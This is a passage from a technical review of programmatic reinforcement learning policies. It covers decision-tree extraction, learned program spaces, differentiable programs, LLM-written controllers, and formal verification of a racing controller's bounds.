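NDPS weighs each disagreement with the teacher by its size, but in many tasks most disagreements are harmless and a few cause failure. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that uses this difference to get smaller decision trees.

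VIPER starts from DAgger, an earlier imitation method that also adds the situations the student reaches and labels them with the teacher's actions. VIPER gives each situation s a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher acts as usual from s. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if it takes action a once and then acts as usual, and the minimum is the value for the worst action. The weight is therefore the largest loss of expected reward that a single wrong action can cause in that situation.

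An example with invented numbers is balancing a pole on a cart. When the pole is upright and still, a push the wrong way is easy to correct, so V might be 100 and the worst Q 99, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to tip, the wrong push makes it fall, so the worst Q might be 5 and the weight 95. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second situation appears 95 times as often as the first. A standard tree-learning algorithm then places its tests where errors do the most harm. VIPER repeats this for several rounds, each time running the latest tree as the controller and adding the situations that arise to the training data. It then returns the best tree from any round.

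Bastani and colleagues constructed a task of T steps to show how badly a plain count of errors can mislead. One policy disagrees with the teacher on only about one step, the one that matters, and earns nothing. Another disagrees on a fixed share of all steps and earns almost the full reward. A learner that counts errors picks the first policy, while one that weights each error by the reward it loses picks the second. They also proved that weighting improves the general method's performance guarantee. The proof requires an error measure with a mathematical property that decision trees lack, so for trees VIPER relies on a heuristic.

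The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from DAgger. They got a perfect score at the video game Pong, at a simplified version of it, and at balancing a pole. For Pong, the trees received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers rather than the screen image. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because they are easier to verify, and did not claim that people could read them. A balanced tree of 999 nodes has 499 tests, but each decision uses only about nine of them, so tracing a decision is far easier than editing the tree.

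Smaller trees may perform worse. *DiPRL* limited VIPER's trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 63 tests. The trees still balanced the pole perfectly, but they averaged 164 points at landing a simulated spacecraft, where the network they copied scored 283, and 0.55 in a grid world with a key and a locked door, where the network scored 0.97. Because *DiPRL* used only one depth limit, these figures don't show how much of the loss a larger tree would recover.

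### Teachers that stay close to their students

A teacher may do things that no program in the chosen language can reproduce, a problem known as the representation gap. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, PROPEL, the 2019 successor to NDPS, deals with this by training the neural teacher under a restriction that keeps its behaviour near what the program can express.

In 2020, Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues published a method for learning state machines that takes the same idea further. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, its teacher is an optimiser that plans a sequence of actions without loops or conditions for a given starting situation. The teacher and student then take turns.

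1. The teacher looks for a sequence that earns a high reward and also stays close to what the current state machine would do.
2. The student groups the actions in that sequence into modes, such as "forward and left" or "back and right".
3. The student searches for the conditions that switch between modes. Each condition compares single measurements with constants, and can join several comparisons with "and" or "or".
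4. The teacher plans again, now staying close to the updated machine.

Without the pull towards the student, a planner might leave a parking space by turning the wheel slightly differently at every moment, and the student would need a mode for each moment to copy it. The pull favours plans made of a few repeated manoeuvres. The finished machine starts once, remembers its current mode and runs until the car is out, whereas NDPS evaluates its racing program afresh at every step.

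Reliable machines were hard to find. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 machines from different random starts and tested each on 100 starting positions. In the conditions they had trained on, the machines got out from 26% of the positions on average. Only two of the 30 succeeded from all 100. The parking controller described earlier is short and easy to follow, so the obstacle here is the search, not program length.

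### Searching a space of program codes

Imitation requires a teacher that can do the task, but LEAPS, Trivedi and colleagues' method for searching numerical codes instead of program text, requires only a reward.

To learn the space of codes, Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs, without reference to any task, and used 35,000 of them for training. An encoder network turns each program into a code, and a decoder network turns the code back into a program. The networks are trained on three objectives at once. First, the decoder should reproduce the original program's text. Second, the decoded program should behave like the original, as measured by the share of steps before their actions first differ. Two ten-step runs that match for six steps and then differ score 0.6, even if they match again later. Third, a third network, given only the code and the state of the grid,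 should predict the original program's actions. This network is used only to shape the space and plays no part in solving tasks.

For a new task, LEAPS draws a batch of codes at random, decodes them into programs, runs the programs on the grid and records their rewards. It then shifts the random draw towards the codes that scored well and repeats.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, each with a top score of 1. LEAPS scored 1.00 at climbing a staircase and at escaping a small maze. It scored 0.81 at adding a marker wherever one already lies, 0.45 at collecting markers from the four corners, and 0.18 at cleaning a house with several rooms. On five of the six tasks it equalled or beat every alternative they tried. The exception was collecting a marker from every cell, where LEAPS scored 0.45 and a neural network given the whole grid as input scored 0.90. Their hand-written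 solution to this task is longer and more complicated than most of the random programs from which LEAPS learned.

In a separate test, the search did worse as the target program became more complicated. The method had to find a program that behaves like a hidden one, and the maximum score was 1.1. It scored 1.06 when the hidden program contained one loop, 0.87 with a loop and an if-else, and 0.57 with a loop, two ifs and an if-else. A person with some training could write any of these programs on half a page.

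The learned space may have been unnecessary. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, compared it with searching the programs directly. A direct search starts from some program and repeatedly moves to a better one that differs in one part, stopping when there is none. Direct search significantly outperformed both LEAPS and HPRL, a later system that also learns a space of codes.

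Researchers had argued for learning a space of programs because neighbouring codes in it give similar behaviour. Carvalho and colleagues found that neighbouring programs in the plain language behave about as similarly, without any training. They also found that a search in the learned space was more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a program better than all its neighbours but worse than others further away. Some of the failures of LEAPS are therefore due to its search method and don't show that the tasks lack a findable program.

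### Programs trained by gradient

Neural networks learn efficiently because a small change to a weight causes a small change in the output, so an algorithm can calculate which way to adjust every weight. But a small change to a threshold in an if-then-else statement usually alters nothing and occasionally switches the action.

One line of work makes programs behave like networks during training. In π-PRL, which Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu published in 2022, a test no longer picks one branch. It computes a value x and gives the "if" branch the share

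σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

with the rest going to the "else" branch. If x is 0.4, the split is about 60 to 40, and if x is 4 it is about 98 to 2. The length of the program is also left open. The controller is a weighted mixture of programs of every permitted length, and training adjusts the mixture along with the constants.

In *DiPRL*, π-PRL produces a single final program by keeping the most probable length, discarding the rest, turning the graded tests back into hard ones and then training the constants further. The discarded parts may have been useful. Of the nine tasks in the experiments, the table shows three in which the score fell sharply: the grid world with the locked door, a two-legged runner that has to clear hurdles, and a four-legged robot in a maze. Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average over three runs.

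| Task | π-PRL mixture | Single program taken from it | After more training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Robot maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL adds a penalty on uncertainty about the program's length. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the weights of the different lengths in the mixture, the penalty rises with the entropy

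H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one length has all the weight. The weight lost by keeping only the most probable length is at most 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a small H means that little disappears. With a maximum depth of six, DiPRL aims for an H of about 0.18, which permits a loss of up to 16%. In practice H ended much lower. A penalty that is too strong from the start settles on a poor program before training has explored the better ones, so the method adjusts its strength as it goes.

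This guarantee covers the choice of program length but not the switch from graded to hard thresholds in the program's tests. In the hurdles task, the π-PRL mixture already put almost all its probability on one length, yet the score still collapsed when the mixture was converted into a program. The paper attributes the collapse to the switch in thresholds. DiPRL avoided the collapse in its own runs, but the theory does not explain why.

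The printed example is a controller for the pole on a cart. It moves the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × rate of turn > 0,

and right otherwise. This single test earns the maximum score of 500. However, the programs behind the published averages for this task are four or five levels deep. The entropy penalty pushes training towards one definite program, and nothing in it favours a short one. On the weak car in the valley, DiPRL's programs averaged 3.7 levels and π-PRL's 1.3. The deeper programs did much better, but Orfanos and Lelis had solved a version of that task with one test.

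Each extra level is also harder to read than in an ordinary decision tree, because every test weighs all the inputs. The spacecraft has eight inputs, so a chain of four tests contains 36 constants. DiPRL scored 260 on this task, close to a neural network's 283, but these programs are more like the rewritten networks of the previous section than the rule for escaping a corridor.

### Whether programs cope better with new situations

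The papers on racing, Karel and parking all claimed that programs generalise better than networks, meaning that they keep working in situations unlike those in training. In the racing experiments, Verma and colleagues trained drivers on two tracks and tested the drivers from each on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the neural networks crashed on all four.

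Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the difference came from speed. The networks had learned to drive fast on tracks that allowed it, and then met sharper bends. The programs were slower everywhere. To test this, they left the network as it was and changed the reward, which at each moment is

V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. If d is 1 at the edge, as in the TrackPos sensor, and the car points straight along the track, the reward is V × (β − |d|). Extra speed then raises the reward anywhere on the road when β = 1. When β = 0.5, it raises the reward only in the middle half of the road, and closer to the edge it lowers the reward. On the centre line, extra speed stops raising the reward once the car points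 about 27 degrees away from the track with β = 0.5, compared with 45 degrees with β = 1.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 cautious networks on the easy track, and 13 learned to complete it. Of these 13, 76% also completed the first new track and 69% the second. Only four of 15 networks learned to finish the hard track, but all four also completed both new tracks. The table lists their average lap times alongside the earlier results.

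| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 |

So a neural network can transfer to new tracks, and after training on the hard track it can drive them faster than the program. However, the percentages exclude networks that never learned their own training track. Of all 30 networks trained on the easy track, about a third could drive each new one. The program transferred in all three of Verma and colleagues' runs, but each run had a competent neural teacher and a sketch designed by people who knew that PID formulas suit the task.

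The programs' code is consistent with the explanation based on speed. The acceleration program from the easy track targets an engine speed of 0.64 near the centre line and 0.60 elsewhere. The one from the hard track targets 0.44 and 0.40. Both keep the engine speed nearly constant regardless of the road ahead, so they don't speed up on a long straight as a racing driver would. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs that drove the training tracks faster would also crash on new ones, but they did not test this.

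### The same inputs for both

In the Karel tasks, the programs and some of the neural networks differed in what they could observe. A Karel program senses only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks that Trivedi and colleagues tested took the whole grid as input. Because that input changes with the size of the grid, they had to retrain the network from scratch for the 100 by 100 staircase and maze.

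Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same local perceptions as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The table shows scores on the small training grids and then on the large ones. Its first two columns of results come from Trivedi and colleagues.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network seeing the whole grid | Simple network with local inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
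| Escape a maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Collect from every cell | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

The simple network scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks at 100 by 100. It equalled the programs on two of them and was far ahead on two others. Local inputs alone do not explain this success, because Trivedi and colleagues had already tried a network with the same perceptions as the programs and a built-in memory, and it scored 0.13 on the staircase even at the small size. Replacing the memory with the last action made the network much easier to train. Rajabpour and colleagues also tuned their network carefully, over settings that allow 216 combinations, which may account for part of its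 lead.

A simple loop that moves forward and puts down a marker wherever it detects one can solve the task of adding to existing markers on a grid of any size. LEAPS did not find a program that carries over, scoring 0.81 on the small grid but 0.21 on the large one. Even when the language can express a general solution, a search guided only by scores on small grids may return a different program.

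In the parking task, the gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues compared 30 state machines with 15 neural networks. The networks got out from 86% of the starting positions in training but only 18% in the test, while the state machines fell from 26% to 16%. The state machines had a smaller drop largely because their success rate was already low in training.

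Two of the 30 machines solved all 100 test positions and none of the 15 networks did, which Rajabpour and colleagues see as a small advantage for programs. These samples are too small to support much. If each network also had a one in 15 chance of solving every position, a batch of 15 would contain no success about a third of the time.

### A maze that needs a queue

Harder benchmarks might reveal differences between programs and networks even if ordinary ones don't. Rajabpour and colleagues argue for tasks that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a modified Karel maze. In the usual version, the robot always has a wall beside it and can get out by following the wall on its right. In theirs, the corridors are two cells wide, so the robot has to remember where it has been to take the shortest route.

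Neural networks with a memory, trained on mazes of 20 by 20 cells, scored 0.09 on average. The programs came from FunSearch, a system that has a language model propose new versions of a program and keeps those that score well. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. A queue holds the cells still to be explored. This program scored 1.00 on mazes of 20 by 20 and of 100 by 100 cells.

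Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between cells. The next cell in the queue may be at the far end of another corridor, and a real robot would have to travel there. The program avoids this travel by searching a map. Its listing shows that it reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, and plans the whole route before converting it into moves. The prompt to the language model had explained how to get these positions.

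However, Rajabpour and colleagues pose the task for a robot that senses only the cells around it. They criticised the earlier Karel experiments for giving programs and networks different inputs, and their own comparison has the same problem with the advantage reversed. The result also comes from a single run of FunSearch. They call it a proof of concept, and it does show that program search can find an algorithm that works at any size. It does not show whether a program would beat a network that had the same map, or whether program search could solve the maze with local sensing alone.

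The difference in inputs is easy to find because anyone who knows Python can see in the listing which inputs the program uses. The listing also contains a small, harmless mistake. The program marks the row and column numbers of the starting cell as visited instead of the cell itself, so the search looks at that cell twice.

The networks that Verma and colleagues trained did crash, and those that saw the whole Karel grid did fail on larger grids. But these results no longer support the claim that a controller generalises better because it is a program. In racing and in Karel, networks generalised about as well as programs when given a different reward or different inputs.

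A restricted language with few sensors may still have a more modest advantage, because it rules out many of the over-specialised solutions a network can learn before training begins. To get the same effect with a network, Rajabpour and colleagues had to work out which inputs to remove and how to change the reward to encourage caution, and 17 of their 30 networks still failed to learn the easy track. But the language's designer has to make similar choices, and the racing searches without a sketch found nothing in twelve hours.

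## Simulation experiments with programs written by language models

In the searches described so far, people supplied knowledge of the task through the sketch, the grammar or the teacher. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, is another source of that knowledge. Its training text includes a lot of human-written code, so when a prompt describes a control task, the model tends to produce the kind of program an engineer might try first. Several research groups now use language models to propose candidate programs, instead of enumeration or random edits.

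### The loop

Bosio and Mueller (2024) built a simple version of the loop in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*. They modelled it on FunSearch, the system that found the maze program.

1. A person writes a description of the task, a scoring function that runs a simulator, and a starter program, which may simply act at random.
2. The system builds a prompt from two of the best programs so far, an instruction to improve on them, and the empty header of a new version.
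3. The language model fills in the new version. Its own weights never change.
4. A simulator runs the new program in a sandbox, where faulty code can do no damage, and adds up the reward.
5. The system discards programs that crash or score badly, stores the good ones, and returns to step 2.

Ten populations of programs evolve separately, which keeps the search from converging too early on one approach. Random strings of code almost never run, whereas a model trained on code usually gets the syntax right. Bosio and Mueller also expect the model to tend to write concise, readable programs, because people wrote the examples it learned from.

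The opaque language model plays no part in control once the search ends, so readers and proof tools have to deal only with the finished program. The finished program is also faster. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) timed their programs on Atari video games. A finished program chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for a neural controller and 1.29 seconds for a language model that picked every action itself. A game running at 60 frames a second leaves about 17 milliseconds per decision, which is too short for the language model.

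### A pendulum and a ball in a cup

Bosio and Mueller's first task is to swing a pendulum upright with a motor that supplies only a sixth of the torque needed to lift it from the horizontal. The best program has six lines, which amount to this:

```
x = angle from upright, computed from two sensor readings
if x is between -0.5 and 0.5:  torque = 5x - 0.9 × rate of turn
otherwise:                     torque = 1 in the direction of motion
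```

When the pendulum is far from upright, the motor pushes at full strength in the direction the pendulum is already moving, so every swing adds energy. Within about 29 degrees of upright, the program switches to a gentler correction. Both the problem and this solution are standard in textbooks, so the strategy may have come more from the model's training data than from the search.

Someone reading the code can find a gap that a score would hardly reveal. A pendulum hanging perfectly still has no direction of motion, so the code returns zero torque and the pendulum never starts. Signs are harder to check. Bosio and Mueller restate the correction as 5θ − 0.9θ̇, where θ is the angle from upright and θ̇ is its rate of change. In their equation of motion, positive torque increases θ, so the 5θ term would push the pendulum over. The code has a minus sign in front of one sensor reading that seems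 to be missing from the formula.

The second task is to catch a ball on a string in a moving cup. The program sets a target position for the cup, and a standard feedback controller moves the cup there. The program has 22 lines and ten tests, three of which can never succeed. Two check whether the cup is beyond 0.8 metres, but the cup cannot move more than 0.25 metres from the centre. The third checks whether the ball is beyond 0.8 metres, but the string is only 0.3 metres long.

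Bosio and Mueller made a simplified version of the program by removing the dead tests by hand. They also watched the simulation, saw that the ball often hit the side of the cup, and added two lines to the original program to lower the cup when the ball is well above it. The number of misses fell clearly over 10,000 simulated episodes. Because they had designed the system, the result does not show that an outsider could do the same.

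Each run sampled about 10,000 programs, and finding a successful one took about ten hours on a single graphics card. Bosio and Mueller also had to adjust both reward functions by trial and error. They did not compare the programs with a neural controller.

### Better starting points in Karel

A language model can also just supply the starting programs for a search. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the first Karel programs, then improved them by hill climbing, the direct search that Carvalho and colleagues had used. GPT-4 often made mistakes in Karel's unusual syntax, so they had it write restricted Python and converted the result to Karel's language. On the Snake task, this raised the share of valid programs from 30% to 99%.

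At each step, hill climbing tries k small variations of the current program. Liu and colleagues increase k as the search uses up its budget:

log₂ k = (1 − r) log₂ 32 + r log₂ 2048,

where r rises from 0 to 1. So k starts at 32, reaches 256 when r is one half, and ends at 2,048. If the first draft is nearly right, a few cheap repairs are enough, and the search widens only if they fail.

The clearest gain came in DoorKey, where the robot must pick up a marker in one room, which opens a door, and then put a marker down at a goal in the next room. GPT-4's drafts scored about 0.5. The draft printed by Liu and colleagues already has one stage for each room but navigates badly, and hill climbing repaired the navigation. The method reached a perfect score after about 500,000 programs, while rival program searches had not reached one after a million. Each program ran from 32 starting states, so the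 search took about 16 million simulated runs.

Other tasks needed little or no search. The best unimproved drafts scored 1.00 on the staircase and four-corners tasks. They averaged 0.95 on the task of collecting a marker from every cell, compared with 0.45 for LEAPS.

Prior knowledge did not fully replace search. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its own DoorKey programs, using rewards or a record of the run as feedback, but improvement levelled off within two of the five rounds. They compared their method only with other program searches, by reward and number of programs evaluated, so the experiments provide no evidence about neural controllers or program length.

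### Landing a spacecraft

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with a neural network baseline on the task of landing a simulated spacecraft. The network learned the task over a million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With about 45 calls to the model, scores depended heavily on what the prompt contained. Two methods averaged 9 and 6 points with prompts that included little beyond earlier programs and their scores. A third method, which added statistics from the episodes, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, averaged 67. A longer run of the third method, with 200 calls and about a million simulated steps, produced a 59-line program that averaged 144.

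The network averaged 214 points. The program nevertheless reached the success threshold of 200 points in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for the network, and Guo and colleagues present this as greater reliability. During the search, they scored each program on ten episodes. If the success rates also come from ten episodes, the difference is one landing. They also report no spread for the 200-call result, although the same method's 45-call results varied widely between runs. The network was not a strong baseline either, since the one in *DiPRL* scored 283 at landing a simulated spacecraft.

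The excerpt that Guo and colleagues print divides the descent into three altitude bands, each with its own speed limit. In every band, the program checks whether the spacecraft is falling too fast before it checks for tilt. A spacecraft that is both tilted and falling too fast therefore fires its main engine before it straightens up, which also pushes it sideways. An engineer could change this behaviour by swapping two tests.

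### Whole programs for video games

Ahmed and colleagues treat discrete and continuous actions differently. In games with a few possible actions, the language model writes the whole controller. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects as numbers, not the screen image. After each game, the model revises its latest program using the score and a record of play. Each run allows 20 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

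Their example from Pong shows how little may need to change. An early program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and held still within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8. The next version aimed at

predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

and narrowed the tolerance to 4 pixels. It scored +18, out of a possible 21. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and moving down the screen at 3 pixels per step, with heights counted from the top, and the paddle is at 106. The old program holds still, because the gap is only 6 pixels. The new one predicts a height of 115 and moves the paddle down.

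The search took seven calls and about 25,000 steps of play. VIPER's perfect-scoring trees for Pong could contain hundreds of tests. The new program has four tests, two of which only check that the paddle and ball are present. Multiplying speed by time helps keep it short, because a tree of single-input tests has to approximate that product piece by piece.

On all six Atari games, the programs scored higher than networks trained with PPO for 100,000 steps. Networks trained for 20 million steps scored higher than the programs on three games and lower on the other three. For the programs, Ahmed and colleagues report the best single episode in each run, which overstates their typical performance because their scores vary a lot between episodes. Of 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier program in the same run. The system always revises the latest program, even after a bad change, but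 keeps a copy of the best one.

Unlike most of the earlier synthesisers, language models also write comments, which can be wrong and mislead readers who rely on them. In the Pong program, one comment describes the ball's movement over about ten steps, but the code looks five steps ahead. Another describes holding the centre position when there is no ball, but the code leaves the paddle where it is.

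### Features with fitted weights

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the language model writes only a list of features and an optimiser sets their weights. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo, is one of the ten tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 received 40 recorded steps of random movement and wrote 14 short formulas, including the sum of the back leg's joint angles and a sine wave that acts as a clock. The controller is

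action = clip(W φ̂(o, t)),

where φ̂(o, t) is the list of feature values for observation o at time t, rescaled by their past average and spread. W is a table of weights, and "clip" keeps the torques within the permitted range. Six joints and 14 features make 84 weights. The optimiser changes them all slightly at random, runs episodes to see which changes raise the reward, and moves the weights that way. The language model never sees the weights or revises its features. The system tries six independent lists of features and keeps the best controller.

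The cheetah ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps and scored 3,959. The only neural baseline on these tasks is a published result for CQL, a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded data, which scored −1.3 on the cheetah task. Ahmed and colleagues did not run the same optimiser on the raw sensor readings, so their results do not show how much the language model's features contributed. Some of the other scores are also hard to interpret. The controller for a humanoid robot typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point but still scored 473, above CQL's 393, because the task also rewards staying upright.

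The feature list is readable by itself because each formula has a plain meaning, which partly satisfies what Lipton calls decomposability. But the published listing omits the 84 weights that determine how the controller uses the 14 formulas. Tracing one decision by hand would require evaluating all 14 formulas and doing 14 rescalings and 84 multiplications.

The formulas can mislead a reader who doesn't have the other numbers. The forward-speed feature, for example, is tanh(v), where v is the speed. This function flattens out as v grows, rising only from 0.995 to 0.9999 between 3 and 5 metres per second. The rescaling divides each feature by its past spread, which can magnify such a tiny change. Without knowing that spread, a reader might conclude that the controller hardly responds to changes in speed around the cheetah's average of 4.25 metres per second.

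This kind of controller has one advantage over a large tree. It has no branches, so raising a feature's value always pushes a given joint the same way, up to the torque limits. Someone with the weights could see which features matter most for each joint and delete those with negligible weights. Ahmed and colleagues report that the cheetah's larger weights were mainly on features describing its physical state, with smaller weights on the clocks. A reader can use this pattern to describe the controller in general terms, but not to calculate the next torque in their head.

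### Code that does nothing

All four projects score candidates by reward alone, so useless lines don't lower a program's score. The lengths in the table exclude headers, comments and blank lines, except for the spacecraft program's length of 59, which Guo and colleagues reported.

| Task | Search effort | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Bosio and Mueller) | about 10,000 programs | 6 lines |
| Ball in cup (Bosio and Mueller) | about 10,000 programs | 22 lines |
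| Spacecraft (Guo and colleagues) | 200 calls | 59 lines |
| Pong (Ahmed and colleagues) | 7 calls | 17 lines |
| Flappy Bird (Ahmed and colleagues) | 20 calls | 60 lines |
| HalfCheetah (Ahmed and colleagues) | 6 calls, then weight fitting | 14 features, 84 weights |

The Flappy Bird program steers a bird through gaps between pipes by either flapping or doing nothing. It survived for all 20,000 steps of the test. Three of its conditions return "do nothing" if the bird is falling quickly, but the next line in each case also returns "do nothing", so these conditions cannot affect the action. The bird's speed affects the action only in a narrow strip near the top of the screen.

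Unlike the dead tests in the ball-in-cup program, these three can succeed, so a tool that looks for code that never runs would miss them. A reader skimming the program would wrongly think that it adjusts to falling speed at every distance from the pipes, but changing the speed limit in any of the three would have no effect.

Ahmed and colleagues' description of their revisions suggests that such code grows because successive versions typically add structure for particular situations and seldom replace the whole controller. They tell the model to prefer a few clear cases for games, but for continuous control they tell it that "a term that turns out to be useless costs nothing". That is roughly true for the optimiser, but a reader has to consider every term until they find that its weight is negligible.

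Guo and colleagues report the opposite trend and conclude that longer evolution yields simpler programs. They write that the code shrank from 80 lines to 59 when the number of calls rose from 45 to 200, but their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the 45-call programs, which would mean the code grew. The lengths also come from separate runs, so they cannot show how a program's size changes during one search.

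### Choosing a simpler program

A search can also treat simplicity as a goal. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Each of their programs predicts the next move of a human or a language model in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, rather than controlling anything.

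Wang and colleagues measure complexity by Halstead effort, a heuristic from software engineering. It counts operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables and numbers. With N₁ operators in total, η₁ of them distinct, and N₂ operands in total, η₂ of them distinct,

effort = (η₁/2 × N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) log₂(η₁ + η₂).

The first factor stands for difficulty and the rest for size. The line `torque = 5 * x - 0.9 * w` has four operators, three of them distinct, and five operands, all distinct. Its difficulty is 1.5, its size is 9 × 3 = 27, and its effort is 40.5. The measure penalises padding heavily, since writing the same line twice doubles both difficulty and size and raises the effort to 162, although the program does nothing new.

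AlphaEvolve searched for programs that predicted well and had low effort. Wang and colleagues then considered the programs on the trade-off curve, meaning those that no other program beat on one measure without being worse on the other. Many programs predicted about equally well but differed in complexity, so the researchers chose the simplest one within 0.005 of the best prediction score. Random guessing scores 0.333 on this scale, and the program chosen for one of the language models scored 0.491.

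The same rule would work for controllers. With the one-second tolerance Verma and colleagues applied to lap times, it would drop the if-then-else test from their racing program on the easy track and keep it on the hard one. The tolerance has to be wider than the noise in the scores, so a search that scores each program on ten episodes would need many more episodes to apply the rule safely.

The simplest program is not necessarily short. The one that Wang and colleagues chose for human players has about 55 lines, and the one for GPT-5.1 has about 130. The longer program defines a helper function but never calls it, because it repeats the same calculation a few lines later. Halstead effort also measures only the text of a program, so a loop over five readings gets the same value as a loop over 5,000, although only the first is practical to work through by hand.

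### From search cost to reading cost

For the earlier methods, the main difficulty was finding a good program at all. If a language model can write 60 lines of working control code in 20 calls, the main limit may become how much code a person can check carefully. The Flappy Bird run used about 96,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) and 21,000 steps of play, while PPO needed two million steps for similar results. Each further call produces another complete version, and anyone who wants to approve every version has to read the whole program again or work out what has changed.

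These experiments support that shift only for simple tasks. DoorKey still took 16 million simulated runs, and the six-line pendulum program came from a search through thousands of candidates. The humanoid did not learn to walk. Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used language models from 2024. Newer models may further reduce the amount of searching needed, but harder tasks will also tend to need longer programs.

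The controllers here are also all short enough to read. Sixty lines fit on a page or two, and a careful reader can find the tests that do nothing. The same language models could also remove these tests, if someone checks that the shorter program still behaves the same. None of the four projects measured how long readers take or how many mistakes they make, and Bosio and Mueller suggest user studies as a next step.

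## What can be proved about a synthesised program

Formal verification can rule out a fault even in situations that nobody thought to try, because a proof covers every allowed input. Reading and simulation cannot do this, although a careful reader can find a line of code that does nothing, and a simulator can show how a controller behaves in the situations simulated. The proof's value depends on which property it establishes and how well the mathematical model matches the real system.

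### Searching for a counterexample

A proof tool usually checks a property by searching for a counterexample, an input on which the program violates the property. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the standard check, in which the property is written as a formula and a solver does the search. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input. The solver is usually an SMT solver, which decides whether any values of the unknowns can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

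The racing program worked through earlier makes a good example. Verma and colleagues proved that its acceleration command cannot jump while the engine speed is nearly steady. If the changes between the last six engine readings add up to less than 0.006, ignoring their signs, the last two commands differ by less than 0.49. A solver could check this by looking for values that satisfy all of these conditions, where t is the latest step:

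```
(inside the band at t and target(t) = 0.44) or (outside it and target(t) = 0.40)
accel(t) = 3.97  × (target(t) - rpm(t))
         + 0.01  × (sum of target(t) - rpm over the last five readings)
         + 48.79 × (rpm(t-1) - rpm(t))
the same conditions for step t-1
total change over the last six rpm readings < 0.006
accel(t) and accel(t-1) differ by 0.49 or more
```

The last line is the negation of the claim. No values satisfy all the conditions, and in this case a reader can show why by hand. Between one command and the next, the car may cross the edge of the centre band, which changes the target by 0.04. The three terms can then change by at most these amounts:

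- **Gap term:** the target changes by 0.04 and the latest reading by less than 0.006, so the limit is 3.97 × 0.046 = 0.183.
- **Sum term:** five targets change by 0.04 each, and the newest reading replaces one that differs from it by less than 0.006. The limit is 0.01 × 0.206 = 0.002.
- **Rate term:** it can change by no more than the last two changes in engine speed combined, so the limit is 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293.

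Before rounding, the total is 0.477, which is below 0.49. This calculation uses the printed constants and differs from the derivation that Verma and colleagues used. The bound cannot be much tighter. A solver could refute a bound of 0.47 by returning five readings of 0.4000 followed by one of 0.3941, because the car enters the band at the last step and the command jumps from 0 to about 0.472.

Even a small property like this is easy to state wrongly. Verma and colleagues number their time steps forwards, but with that numbering their printed formula mostly limits readings taken after the two commands, and the claim is false. The claim is true if the steps count backwards from the latest one, which fits their explanation in words.

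They also proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03 if the engine reading stays between 0 and 1 and the car stays on the track. Calculating the exact range by hand gives about −51.19 to 50.55, so the proved bounds are correct but slightly loose. The program gets near these extremes only if the engine reading jumps between 0 and 1 in a single step. The simulator clips the commands anyway, so an engineer learns almost nothing from these bounds.

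### The program alone and the program in its environment

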